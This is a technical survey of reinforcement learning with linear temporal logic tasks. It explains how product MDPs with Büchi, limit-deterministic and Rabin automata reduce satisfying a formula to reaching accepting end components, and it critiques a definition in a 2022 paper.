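# Reducing cost optimisation under temporal-logic tasks to reachability, and what the reduction guarantees

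## Tasks, costs and decision processes

Planning under temporal-logic constraints is a field of sequential decision-making in which a designer writes the task as a logical formula about everything a system will ever do, and treats the cost of doing it (time, energy, effort) as a separate number. The agent, such as a robot or routing software, should satisfy the formula with the highest possible probability and, among the ways of doing so, choose one with low cost. The field takes its formulas from program verification and its setting from reinforcement learning, where an agent must find a good way to act in an environment whose behaviour it does not know in advance. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm called LTL Constrained Planning, named after linear temporal logic, the language of the formulas. The algorithm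 reduces the problem to reaching certain sets of states at low cost, and the paper proves how many samples of the environment it needs.

### Decision processes and their costs

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts step by step under uncertainty. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function $P(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there, which is called the Markov property. The usual model also includes a distribution over starting states and a cost $C(s,a)$ for every step. Logical tasks also need a labelling function, which lists the elementary facts that hold in each state, such as "the robot is in the office" or "the packet is safe". Formulas refer to these labels, so the same formula can be used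 in buildings with different floor plans.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Executing it once produces a run, the infinite sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ that the system passes through. Because the transitions are random, one policy can produce many different runs. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) also allows policies that depend on the whole history, since the best policy for a logical task generally needs memory.

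The expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ adds up what the agent pays along a run and averages over runs:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} C(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This is useful when the payments stop, for instance because the robot reaches its goal and switches off. A robot that patrols for ever and pays at least some fixed amount at every step has an infinite total whatever it does. For tasks of that kind the natural measure is the long-run average cost per step,

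$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

which ignores whatever happens only finitely often. A fee of a million, paid once, adds nothing to it. Most of reinforcement learning takes yet another route and discounts, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below one; the sum then stays finite, but the distant future hardly counts.

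### Formulas about infinite runs

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic into computer science in 1977 to specify how programs should behave. Its formulas combine elementary facts using "and", "or", "not" and the four temporal operators X ("at the next step"), G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). Let $w$ be the sequence of labels along a run, and let $w[j{:}]$ be $w$ without its first $j$ labels. The sequence $w$ satisfies X φ if $w[1{:}]$ satisfies φ. It satisfies φ U ψ if, for some $j \geq 0$, $w[j{:}]$ satisfies ψ and $w[k{:}]$ satisfies φ for every $k < j$. F φ is an abbreviation for "true U φ", and G φ for "not F not φ".

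Nesting operators gives short formulas for tasks that are awkward to express any other way. FG a requires that a always holds from some point on, however late that point comes. GF a requires that a holds infinitely often. Voloshin and colleagues use GF(o and XF c) for a robot that must walk between an office and a coffee room forever. The formula requires that, infinitely often, the robot is in the office and later reaches the coffee room.

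How much of a run one has to see before one can judge it differs sharply from formula to formula.

| Formula | Task | What a finite stretch of a run can settle |
|---|---|---|
| a and X a | a now and at the next step | everything, after two steps |
| G safe | always safe | failure, never success |
| F goal | eventually at the goal | success, never failure |
| FG a | eventually always a | neither |
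| GF(o and XF c) | office and coffee room for ever | neither |

Yang and colleagues follow a classification by Zohar Manna and Pnueli and call a formula finitary if there is a horizon $H$ such that the first $H$ steps always decide it. Of the formulas in the table, only "a and X a" is finitary. Most familiar control exercises are not. Keeping a pole balanced on a cart is G up, driving an underpowered car up a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is FG up. A deadline would make any of them finitary, but the formulas would be long, since "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of a hundred terms. The distinction matters for learning because any experiment stops after finitely many steps, but whether FG a holds depends on all the steps after that.

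The probability of satisfaction $\mathbb{P}[\pi \models \varphi]$ is the probability that a run of the policy $\pi$ satisfies the formula $\varphi$. Each run either satisfies $\varphi$ or does not.

### A packet, a hacker and a perverse price

Voloshin and colleagues use a small network to show the problem with giving violations a high cost and then minimising cost. A packet must travel between two computers without interference, so the formula is G safe. Under policy 1, the packet takes a route where a hacker always reads it and passes it on. Under policy 2, the hacker steals the packet with probability $p$, and otherwise it arrives untouched. No run of policy 1 is safe, while a run of policy 2 is safe with probability $1-p$, so the designer wants policy 2.

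Now suppose that the designer has only costs to work with: $R$ per step once the packet has arrived and $S$ per step once it is in the thief's hands. Policy 1 always delivers, so its long-run average cost is $g_1 = R$. Policy 2 has average cost $g_2 = pS + (1-p)R$. The difference is

$$g_2 - g_1 = p(S - R),$$

and policy 2 is cheaper only if $R$ exceeds $S$, that is, only if receiving a packet costs more than losing one. With $p = 0.1$ and the sensible prices $R = 1$ and $S = 10$, policy 1 costs 1 and policy 2 costs 1.9, and the minimiser leaks every packet. With the prices swapped the figures are 10 and 9.1 and the right policy wins, for a reason nobody would care to defend.

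This perverse result arises because an average over infinitely many steps is unaffected by a state that the run visits only once. The hacker's reading of the packet therefore adds nothing to the average cost, and afterwards the packet is in the same "received" state as one that nobody has read. A designer could fix this by splitting that state in two and giving each part its own cost. The office-and-coffee robot has a similar problem if a single stretch of corridor joins the two rooms. A policy without memory or randomness always turns the same way in the corridor, so it can keep visiting one room but not both. Yet every cost that depends only on the current state and action has an optimal policy of this kind, so no such cost can make looping between the rooms strictly better than everything else. Recording in the state which room comes next solves this too. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge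 that such additions work, but object that designing them by hand is laborious and takes expertise, while a formula supplies them automatically.

Another reason for separating the task from the cost seems stronger. Real assignments combine requirements with preferences, and a single sum of costs treats both alike, so enough saved fuel will offset a collision. If a formula states the requirements, the cost is needed only to choose among policies that satisfy the formula equally well, and it can still be measured in hours or joules.

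### Whether one number is enough

Many researchers in reinforcement learning would reply that none of this needs logic. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal, the reward (a cost with its sign reversed). In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton claimed that such a signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and regarded methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against their position.

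In the weakest sense, a reward expresses a task if the desired policy maximises it, which makes the hypothesis true but nearly trivial. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to construct such a reward for any deterministic memoryless policy. The reward is +1 when the agent takes the action that the policy would take, and −1 otherwise. The designer must already know the policy to define this reward, so there is nothing left to plan.

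*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as either a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal while every other policy is worse, or a partial ordering of policies or of trajectories of fixed length. It proves that each kind of task includes cases that no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the most recent transition, can express. In one example there are two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. A reward that makes both policies optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so the two policies that choose the same action in both states are optimal too. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid is another task that no Markov reward expresses. Such failures are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies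 at a time in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets could not be expressed by a Markov reward.

The same paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that either returns a reward expressing the task or reports that none exists, but the algorithm needs a full description of the environment. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. This result is perhaps the more troubling one for an agent that does not know its transition probabilities.

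In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) then asked exactly when the hypothesis holds. They start from preferences over histories of observations and actions, rather than over policies, and show that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary between transitions, represents those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four are the classical expected-utility axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth requires that adding the same transition to the start of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor. The two-state example violates the fifth axiom, and a richer state fixes this. However, the theorem considers only finite histories, and no finite history determines whether FG a holds, so the theorem does not directly cover tasks that can be judged only on an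 infinite run.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) comes closest to the problem of satisfying a formula first and minimising cost second. It studies lexicographic objectives, which rank policies by one quantity and use another only to break ties. The paper proves that a single reward can reproduce a ranking built from several discounted rewards only if that ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of them, which a lexicographic ranking is not, except in degenerate cases. The theorem does not directly cover the present problem, because the probability of satisfying a formula is not in general a discounted reward. It also concerns the ranking of all policies, which the paper justifies on the ground that a learner seldom finds the best one in practice. If only the best policy matters, a large enough weight on the first quantity is sufficient in a finite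 discounted MDP, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to distinguish. However, the weight required depends on the gaps between those policies, and hence on the unknown transition probabilities.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and finds that LTL, long-run average reward and reward machines can each express a task that the other two cannot. A reward machine is a finite automaton that assigns rewards according to the history so far. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks these machines as less expressive than LTL, because they have the expressive power of regular expressions and cannot state conditions on an infinite sequence. The two findings are compatible because a reward machine can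 assign any numbers to outcomes, while a formula returns only true or false. A formula alone therefore cannot distinguish a low-cost success from a high-cost one, so the cost must be specified alongside it.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends openness to other languages for goals, on the ground that a scalar reward excludes from the start any goals that one cannot compare or measure on a common scale. This seems a fair conclusion. The reward hypothesis holds up well as a claim about what a designer could encode with the right states and full knowledge of the environment, but it is much weaker as advice on how to write down a task for an agent in unfamiliar surroundings.

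### Constraints on averages and constraints on runs

Constrained MDPs already gave reinforcement learning a way to separate requirements from preferences. The agent maximises one expected reward subject to bounds on the expected sums of others, for example "at most 0.1 collisions per run on average". Such a bound does not restrict how the collisions are distributed across runs. A policy that collides once in every tenth run meets it exactly, and so does a policy that collides a hundred times in one run out of a thousand. Under the formula G safe, the first satisfies the task with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.999. The probability of satisfaction is also an average, but each run counts only as satisfying the formula or violating it, so the probability reflects how often runs fail and not how badly. Which policy a designer should prefer depends on the application. Voloshin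 and colleagues object to expected bounds in safety-critical work and add that thresholds are hard to set and interpret. Maximising the probability of satisfaction requires no threshold.

Constrained MDPs can also violate the expected-utility axioms of independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this for independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option leave their order unchanged. Suppose expected damage may not exceed 1. Option A gives reward 1 and no damage, and option B gives reward 5 and damage 2, so A is preferred because B exceeds the bound. If each is mixed half and half with an option that gives neither reward nor damage, the mixture with B has expected damage 1, which the bound allows. Its expected reward is 2.5, against 0.5 for the mixture with A, so the preference reverses. A lexicographic ranking of two expected quantities satisfies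 independence and violates only continuity, because no reduction in expected cost, however large, makes up for a lower probability of satisfaction.

### The problem to solve

A generative model is a simulator that returns a randomly drawn next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The learner does not see the transition probabilities and has to estimate them from repeated draws.

With access to such a model, Voloshin and colleagues seek an algorithm that returns, with probability $1-\delta$, a policy $\pi$ for which

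$$\big|\mathbb{P}[\pi \models \varphi] - \mathbb{P}[\pi^* \models \varphi]\big| < \epsilon_\varphi \quad\text{and}\quad |V_\pi - V_{\pi^*}| < \epsilon_V.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the lowest-cost policy among those that satisfy φ with the highest possible probability, $V$ measures cost over satisfying runs only, and the user chooses the tolerances $\epsilon_\varphi$ and $\epsilon_V$. The allowance $\delta$ covers the chance that the simulator returns an unrepresentative batch of samples. The bound on cost must be two-sided, because a policy that satisfies φ slightly less often than $\pi^*$ may well have a lower cost.

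## Combining the environment with an automaton for the task

An automaton for a formula is a finite machine that changes state as it reads the labels of a run one by one. Its state records the part of the history that still matters, such as which room the office-and-coffee robot has to visit next, or whether the packet has already reached the hacker. A policy based on both this state and the environment's state does not need the rest of the history.

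### Büchi acceptance

A Büchi automaton has a finite set of states $Q$, an initial state, a set $F \subseteq Q$ of accepting states and a transition function $\delta$. Its letters are the possible labels. If the elementary facts are o (office) and c (coffee room), the four letters are o alone, c alone, both, and neither. For a state $q$ and a letter $\nu$, $\delta(q,\nu)$ is the set of states that the automaton may enter next. A path for a sequence of labels $w_0 w_1 w_2 \ldots$ is a sequence of states $q_0, q_1, q_2, \ldots$ that starts in the initial state and has $q_{i+1} \in \delta(q_i, w_i)$ for every $i$.

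A path is accepting if it visits $F$ infinitely often. The condition depends on which states recur because an infinite path has no last state to check. The automaton accepts a sequence if at least one of the sequence's paths is accepting. In a deterministic automaton, $\delta(q,\nu)$ always contains exactly one state, so each sequence has exactly one path.

The task "office and coffee room for ever", GF(o and XF c), has a deterministic Büchi automaton with three states. The formula holds exactly when the robot visits both rooms infinitely often, since infinitely many office visits can each have a later coffee visit only if there are infinitely many coffee visits too.

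| Current state | Reads o | Reads c | Reads neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| office next (initial) | coffee next | office next | office next |
| coffee next | coffee next | round complete | coffee next |
| round complete (accepting) | coffee next | office next | office next |

On the labels o, neither, c, neither, o, the path goes from "office next" to "coffee next", stays there for one step, reaches "round complete", returns to "office next" and then enters "coffee next" again. If the robot reaches the office and never leaves, the path stays in "coffee next" for ever and the automaton rejects.

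The third state is needed only because acceptance counts visits to states. If "office next" were accepting, a robot that never moved would be accepted. Sickert, Esparza and colleagues put acceptance on transitions instead in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*. The first two states then suffice, and the accepting transition is the one that leaves "coffee next" on reading c. Translating between the two conventions takes polynomial time.

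### A formula that needs a guess

No deterministic Büchi automaton expresses FG a, "eventually always a". If one did, its path on the sequence a, a, a, … would reach an accepting state after finitely many letters. If we then insert a single letter on which a fails and continue with a's, the new sequence still satisfies FG a, so the path must reach an accepting state again after the insertion. Because the automaton is deterministic, the insertion doesn't change the earlier part of the path. Repeating this step forever therefore produces a sequence on which a fails infinitely often but whose path visits accepting states infinitely often. The automaton accepts this sequence even though it violates FG a.

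The remedy is a jump, usually written ε, which moves the automaton to another state without reading a label. One jump is enough for FG a.

| Current state | Reads a | Reads a label without a | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, waiting (initial) | 0 | 0 | to 1 |
| 1, committed (accepting) | 1 | 2 | none |
| 2, failed | 2 | 2 | none |

Jumping amounts to guessing that a will hold from now on. If the guess is right, the path stays in state 1 and the automaton accepts. If a later label lacks a, the path moves to state 2 and stays there. A path can remain in state 0 for any number of steps before jumping, but the automaton does not accept a path that stays there forever, because state 0 is not accepting. A sequence that satisfies FG a has a last label on which a fails, and jumping at any time after that label gives an accepting path.

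According to *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017), Courcoubetis and Yannakakis built on work by Vardi to introduce limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which they used to decide whether a random system satisfies a formula with probability one. Deterministic Büchi automata could not express every formula, and unrestricted nondeterministic ones gave wrong probabilities.

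### Limit-determinism, exactly

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton splits its states into an initial part $Q_N$ and a final part $Q_D$, with no state in both, such that:

1. from a state in $Q_D$, every letter leads to exactly one state, and that state is in $Q_D$;
2. every accepting state is in $Q_D$;
3. every jump starts in $Q_N$ and ends in $Q_D$.

In the automaton for FG a, $Q_N$ contains state 0 and $Q_D$ contains states 1 and 2. A deterministic Büchi automaton also fits the definition, with $Q_N$ empty. Since no path leaves $Q_D$, a path contains at most one jump.

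The general definition by Sickert and colleagues consists of the first two conditions (stated for accepting transitions) and allows any nondeterminism in $Q_N$. In the automata they construct, each letter leads to exactly one state within the initial part, so the jumps are the only choices. Each state of that part is a formula that the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For example, F b becomes "true" after reading b and stays the same on any other letter. Each jump corresponds to a guess that a certain subset of the subformulas beginning with G holds from now on. The construction replaces the subformulas in this subset by "true" and all other G-subformulas by "false", and the final part checks both the guess and the remaining formula. For FG a, the only G-subformula is G a. If the guess is that G a holds, the remaining formula is F true, which is trivial, so the final part only has to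 monitor G a. If the guess is that G a does not hold, the remaining formula is F false, which no run satisfies, so that jump can be removed. The result is the three-state automaton above.

The third condition of Definition 3.2 in the 2022 paper by Voloshin and colleagues wrongly confines jumps to states in the final part of the automaton. The paper cites Sickert and colleagues, whose jumps all start in the initial part. *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2020), *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) also place the jumps in the initial part. The 2023 paper, a follow-up that shares two authors with the 2022 paper, also draws the three-state automaton for an FG formula. The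 error in the 2022 paper is almost certainly a single mistyped subscript, but it would matter to anyone who implemented the definition as printed, for reasons that depend on the product.

### The product MDP

The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs $(s,q)$ of an environment state and an automaton state. Its actions are the environment's actions plus one action $\varepsilon_{q'}$ for each jump to an automaton state $q'$. Writing $u$ for an action, to keep it apart from the label a, the transition rule is

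$$P^\times\big((s,q),u,(s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}P(s,u,s') & \text{if } u \text{ is an environment action and } q'=\delta(q,L(s')),\\ 1 & \text{if } u=\varepsilon_{q'} \text{ is a jump available in } q \text{ and } s'=s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$L(s')$ is the label of the environment state that the agent enters. The automaton also reads the label of the starting state before the first action. An environment action keeps its original cost, $C(s,u)$, and a jump has zero cost. A product state is accepting if its automaton state is accepting, and a run of the product is accepting if it visits accepting states infinitely often.

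The first line of the rule requires each letter to lead from the current automaton state to a single next state. Voloshin and colleagues write the line with $q' \in \delta(q,L(s'))$, and if $\delta(q,L(s'))$ had two members, the probabilities would add up to two. The construction by Sickert and colleagues avoids this problem because its only nondeterministic choices are jumps. Other authors let the policy choose the next automaton state together with each action.

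For example, suppose a robot is either outside a room (out) or inside it (in). The fact a holds inside, and the task is FG a. Outside, the only action is "enter", which succeeds with probability 0.8 and costs 1. Inside, "hold" costs 2 and always keeps the robot in the room, while "rest" costs 1 but has a 0.1 probability that the robot leaves the room. The product with the three-state automaton has six states.

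| Product state | Action | Cost | Next product state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (out, 0) | enter | 1 | (in, 0) with probability 0.8, (out, 0) with 0.2 |
| (out, 0) | jump | 0 | (out, 1) |
| (in, 0) | hold | 2 | (in, 0) |
| (in, 0) | rest | 1 | (in, 0) with probability 0.9, (out, 0) with 0.1 |
| (in, 0) | jump | 0 | (in, 1) |
| (out, 1) | enter | 1 | (in, 1) with probability 0.8, (out, 2) with 0.2 |
| (in, 1) | hold | 2 | (in, 1) |
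| (in, 1) | rest | 1 | (in, 1) with probability 0.9, (out, 2) with 0.1 |
| (out, 2) | enter | 1 | (in, 2) with probability 0.8, (out, 2) with 0.2 |
| (in, 2) | hold | 2 | (in, 2) |
| (in, 2) | rest | 1 | (in, 2) with probability 0.9, (out, 2) with 0.1 |

A robot that starts outside begins in (out, 0). If it enters, jumps once it is inside and then holds forever, it stays in (in, 1), and the run is accepting with probability 1. If it jumps while still outside, it relies on its next attempt to enter, which succeeds with probability 0.8. Resting after a jump has a low cost, but the chance of still being in (in, 1) after $n$ rests is $0.9^n$, so a robot that keeps resting fails the task with probability 1.

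The product can also reject runs that satisfy the formula. A robot that enters and holds but never jumps stays in (in, 0), which is not accepting, although a remains true for ever. A robot that jumps too early, fails to enter, tries again and then holds ends up in (in, 2) for ever, which is not accepting either, although the robot's labels satisfy FG a. Acceptance in the product therefore depends on both the policy's behaviour and its guesses. This does no harm as long as some policy guesses well enough to achieve the true maximum probability of satisfying the formula, as the first policy does here.

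### Guessing before the future is known

With an arbitrary nondeterministic automaton there may be no such policy. Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova (2022), in *On Good-for-MDPs Automata*, give an example in which the environment has no choices. It starts in a state labelled a, then moves to one of two other states, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and stays there for ever. One of these states is labelled a and the other b, so the only possible label sequences are a, a, a, … and a, b, b, b, ….

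The automaton accepts exactly these two sequences, so every run satisfies the task and the true probability is 1. But on reading the first a, the automaton must move to a state that accepts either only a's or only b's from then on. The policy chooses this state before the environment has moved. It can do no better than choose the state that matches the likelier branch, so the highest probability of acceptance in the product is 2/3.

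This automaton satisfies the first two conditions for limit-determinism because its only choice is in the initial state. It confirms the warning by Sickert and colleagues that limit-determinism is in general not enough for computing probabilities. A better automaton would delay the choice until it had read one more letter.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, turned the missing requirement into a definition. An automaton $\mathcal{B}$ is good for MDPs if, for every finite MDP,

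$$\sup_{\pi^\times}\Pr\big[\text{the product run is accepting}\big]=\sup_{\pi}\Pr\big[\mathcal{B}\text{ accepts the labels of the run}\big],$$

where $\pi^\times$ ranges over policies on the product and $\pi$ over policies in the environment. The left side never exceeds the right, because an accepting path can exist only for a sequence that the automaton accepts. For a deterministic automaton the two sides are always equal.

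The limit-deterministic automata of Sickert and colleagues are also good for MDPs. Their proof takes a policy in the environment and adds jumps to it. Almost every run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and visits every state in it infinitely often. If a subformula G ψ can fail from some state in the set, the run returns to that state infinitely often, so ψ fails infinitely often with probability one. If G ψ cannot fail from any state in the set, it holds from then on. The correct guess about which G-subformulas hold is therefore the same for almost all runs that enter the set, and the policy can jump with that guess on entry. The policy can stay in the automaton's initial part until then because a later jump can accept any run that an earlier one could have.

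The misprinted definition provides no such protection. Hahn and colleagues describe an automaton that accepts every sequence over two letters but has to predict each next letter. These predictions can be recast as jumps from an accepting state "choose" to "expect heads" and "expect tails". A correct prediction leads back to "choose", and every other transition on a letter leads to a failed state. If all four states are in the final part, each letter leads to one state and every jump starts in the final part, so the automaton meets Definition 3.2 as printed. If the environment tosses a fair coin at every step, the true probability of acceptance is 1. However, the probability of $n$ correct predictions in a row is $2^{-n}$, so the best probability in the product is 0. The product can also give the wrong cost. In an environment that always shows heads and charges 1 per step, every second step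 of the product would be a free jump, so the long-run average cost would be 1/2 instead of 1. With at most one jump per run, free jumps change neither the total cost nor the long-run average cost.

The guarantee on satisfaction also depends on the unstated premise that the automaton is good for MDPs. Voloshin and colleagues define satisfaction of φ as acceptance in the product, so their probability $\mathbb{P}[\pi \models \varphi]$ is the one on the left of the equation. With the automaton of Schewe and colleagues, an algorithm could meet its specification by coming within $\epsilon_\varphi$ of 2/3, although the true maximum probability is 1. This cannot happen with the standard translations from LTL. For other automata, Schewe and colleagues give a procedure that tests the condition in exponential time, and prove that the problem is at least as hard as any solvable with a polynomial amount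 of memory.

### Rabin automata and the size of the product

For a long time, probabilistic verification avoided guesses by using deterministic Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of sets $(B_1,G_1),\ldots,(B_k,G_k)$. It accepts a path if, for at least one pair, the path visits $B_i$ only finitely often and $G_i$ infinitely often. Büchi acceptance is the special case of one pair with $B_1$ empty. For FG a, two states are enough. The state "last label had a" forms $G_1$, and the state "last label lacked a" forms $B_1$. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton, so the product gives the right probability for every policy, not only the best one.

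Rabin acceptance is more awkward to work with than Büchi acceptance. Under Büchi acceptance, a run succeeds if it keeps returning to an accepting state, whatever else it visits. Under Rabin acceptance, such a run can still fail if it visits certain other states infinitely often. Büchi acceptance therefore makes it easier to attach rewards to automata and to recognise accepting components, the sets of product states in which a run can stay for ever and succeed. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) shows that an earlier reward scheme based on Rabin pairs can miss the best policy.

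In the worst case, both limit-deterministic and deterministic Rabin automata can be doubly exponential in size. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (2018) translates a formula of length $n$ into a limit-deterministic automaton with $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states, and the translation by Sickert and colleagues has a bound of the same order. Sickert and colleagues also construct formulas of length proportional to $k^2$ for which every limit-deterministic automaton has at least $2^{2^k}$ states, which is 256 for $k=3$ and more than four billion for $k=5$. For one fragment of LTL, the limit-deterministic automata are only singly exponential, while the Rabin automata remain doubly exponential.

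The automata for typical formulas are far smaller. Sickert and colleagues compared the number of states in the automata from their translation with the number in those from Rabinizer and ltl2dstar, two programs that produce Rabin automata.

| Formula | Limit-deterministic | Rabinizer | ltl2dstar |
|---|---|---|---|
| (GF a₁ or FG b₁) and (GF a₂ or FG b₂) | 5 | 13 | 4,385 |
| the same with three pairs | 9 | 198 | no result |
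| "GF a₁ to GF a₄ all hold" implies "GF b₁ to GF b₄ all hold" | 6 | 5 | 129 |
| total for a collection of 359 formulas | 9,518 | 10,616 | 382,350 |

The totals are only roughly comparable, because each of the three programs ran out of time or memory on one or two formulas. The limit-deterministic automata also use several accepting sets, and merging these into one, as the 2022 paper requires, adds states. Over the whole collection, they are about a tenth smaller than Rabinizer's automata, so the simpler acceptance condition seems a better reason than size for choosing Büchi automata.

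Automata also differ in their number of jumps, which state counts don't measure. A formula with $k$ G-subformulas can give a state up to $2^k$ jumps, and a learner that does not know the environment has to find out which to take. Hahn and colleagues propose "slim" automata, which are good for MDPs without being limit-deterministic and have at most two successors for each state and letter. Their construction turns a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with $n$ states into one with about $3^n$ states. Much of that growth is unavoidable, since Schewe and colleagues found nondeterministic automata with $n+2$ states for which every equivalent good-for-MDPs automaton has at least $2^n$ states.

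An environment with 1,000 states and an automaton with nine give a product of up to 9,000 states, but a program need not build all of them. Hau and Abate compute product states only when their planner reaches them. The learner also does not have nine times as much to learn about the environment, because the automaton comes from the formula and the designer knows it completely. To simulate the product, a program gets $s'$ from the environment's simulator and looks up $\delta(q,L(s'))$. A single observed move from $s$ to $s'$ determines the next automaton state for every $q$, and Voloshin and colleagues used this in 2023 to generate extra training data from each run.

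### Memory supplied by the automaton

A memoryless policy on the product chooses its action based only on the pair $(s,q)$. To use it in the environment, a controller stores $q$ and, at each step, looks up the policy's choice for $(s,q)$. If the choice is a jump, the controller replaces $q$ with the jump's target and looks up the choice for the new pair. If it is an environment action, the agent performs it and observes the next state $s'$, and the controller replaces $q$ with $\delta(q,L(s'))$. The resulting policy in the environment has finite memory, with no more memory states than the automaton has states.

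On the product, the robot with a single corridor between its two rooms can turn towards the office in (corridor, office next) and towards the coffee room in (corridor, coffee next), although it stands in the same place both times. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. If the automaton is good for MDPs, some policy on the product achieves the highest probability of satisfying the task without using memory or randomness, and a corresponding finite-memory policy does equally well in the environment.

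## Why satisfying the task becomes reaching a set of states

A run of the product succeeds if it visits accepting states infinitely often, so in general no finite part of a run shows whether it succeeds. If the transition probabilities are known, however, we can find the highest probability of success by finding the highest probability of ever entering certain sets of states. Below, $s$ is a product state, $u$ is one of its actions (including jumps), and $P$ is the product's transition function.

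### End components

An end component consists of a non-empty set of states $E$ and, for each state $s$ in $E$, a non-empty set $D(s)$ of allowed actions. It satisfies two conditions:

1. if $s \in E$, $u \in D(s)$ and $P(s,u,s')>0$, then $s' \in E$;
2. from every state in $E$, some sequence of allowed actions has a positive probability of leading to any other state in $E$.

An agent that takes only allowed actions therefore stays in $E$ whatever the random outcomes, and it always remains possible for the agent to return to any state it has visited.

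*An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) points out that if two end components share a state, their union is also an end component. This holds because a run can pass from one to the other through the shared state. Merging overlapping components until no larger one exists gives the maximal end components, and each state belongs to at most one of them. An accepting component is a maximal end component that contains at least one accepting state.

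The six-state product for the robot that must eventually stay in a room has three maximal end components.

| States | Allowed actions | Accepting component? |
|---|---|---|
| (out, 0), (in, 0) | enter, hold, rest | no |
| (in, 1) | hold | yes |
| (out, 2), (in, 2) | enter, hold, rest | no |

"Rest" is not an allowed action in (in, 1), because it leads to (out, 2) with probability 0.1. The state (out, 1) is accepting but lies in no end component, since its only action leads away and nothing leads back. A run can visit it at most once, so it contributes nothing to acceptance. No end component contains a jump, because no path leads back after one, so the automaton makes no further guesses inside an accepting component.

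### What a run repeats for ever

For each run under any policy, with or without memory, let $E$ be the set of states the run visits infinitely often, and for each $s \in E$ let $D(s)$ be the set of actions it takes infinitely often in $s$. These sets are nonempty because the product has finitely many states and actions. With probability 1, $E$ and $D$ form an end component.

To prove the first condition, suppose that a run takes action $u$ in state $s$ infinitely often and that $P(s,u,s')=p>0$. Each use of $u$ in $s$ leads to $s'$ with probability $p$, whatever happened before, so the probability that $n$ uses in a row all miss $s'$ is $(1-p)^n$, which tends to 0. If the run enters $s'$ only finitely often, then every use of $u$ in $s$ after some point misses $s'$. This has probability 0 for any given point, and there are countably many points, so the probability of such a run is 0. Hence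 $s'$ belongs to $E$ with probability 1.

The second condition follows from the run's long-term behaviour. After some step, the run no longer visits the states or takes the actions that occur in it only finitely often. From then on, it stays in $E$ and takes only actions in $D$. Since it keeps returning to every state in $E$, the part of the run between a visit to $s$ and a later visit to $t$ is a path from $s$ to $t$ that uses only actions in $D$.

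There are finitely many accepting states, so a run that visits accepting states infinitely often must visit at least one of them infinitely often. A run is therefore accepting exactly if $E$ contains an accepting state. In that case, the maximal end component containing $E$ is an accepting component. With probability 1, every accepting run thus enters an accepting component and eventually stays there.

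The converse is false, because a run that stays in an accepting component can satisfy the task but need not. The office-and-coffee robot fails if it never leaves the office, even though the accepting component that contains the office also contains the whole route to the coffee room and back.

Under Büchi acceptance, a program needs to examine only the maximal end components, because adding states to an accepting component cannot make it non-accepting. Added states can do so under Rabin acceptance, so the program has to search the smaller components as well.

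### Succeeding inside an accepting component

Inside an accepting component, a policy satisfies the task with probability 1 if it gives every allowed action some probability and never takes any other. Let $n \geq 2$ be the number of states in the component, $\eta$ the smallest probability that the policy gives to an allowed action, and $p_{\min}$ the smallest non-zero transition probability. By the second condition, a path of at most $n-1$ steps leads from any state to any chosen state $t$. Wherever the run is, it therefore visits $t$ within the next $n-1$ steps with probability at least

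$$q = (\eta\, p_{\min})^{\,n-1}.$$

The probability of missing $t$ during $k$ successive stretches of $n-1$ steps is at most $(1-q)^k$, which tends to 0 as $k$ grows. The run therefore visits $t$ with probability 1. The same argument applies again after each visit, so the run visits $t$ infinitely often, and $t$ can be the accepting state. (If the component has only one state, there is nothing to prove.)

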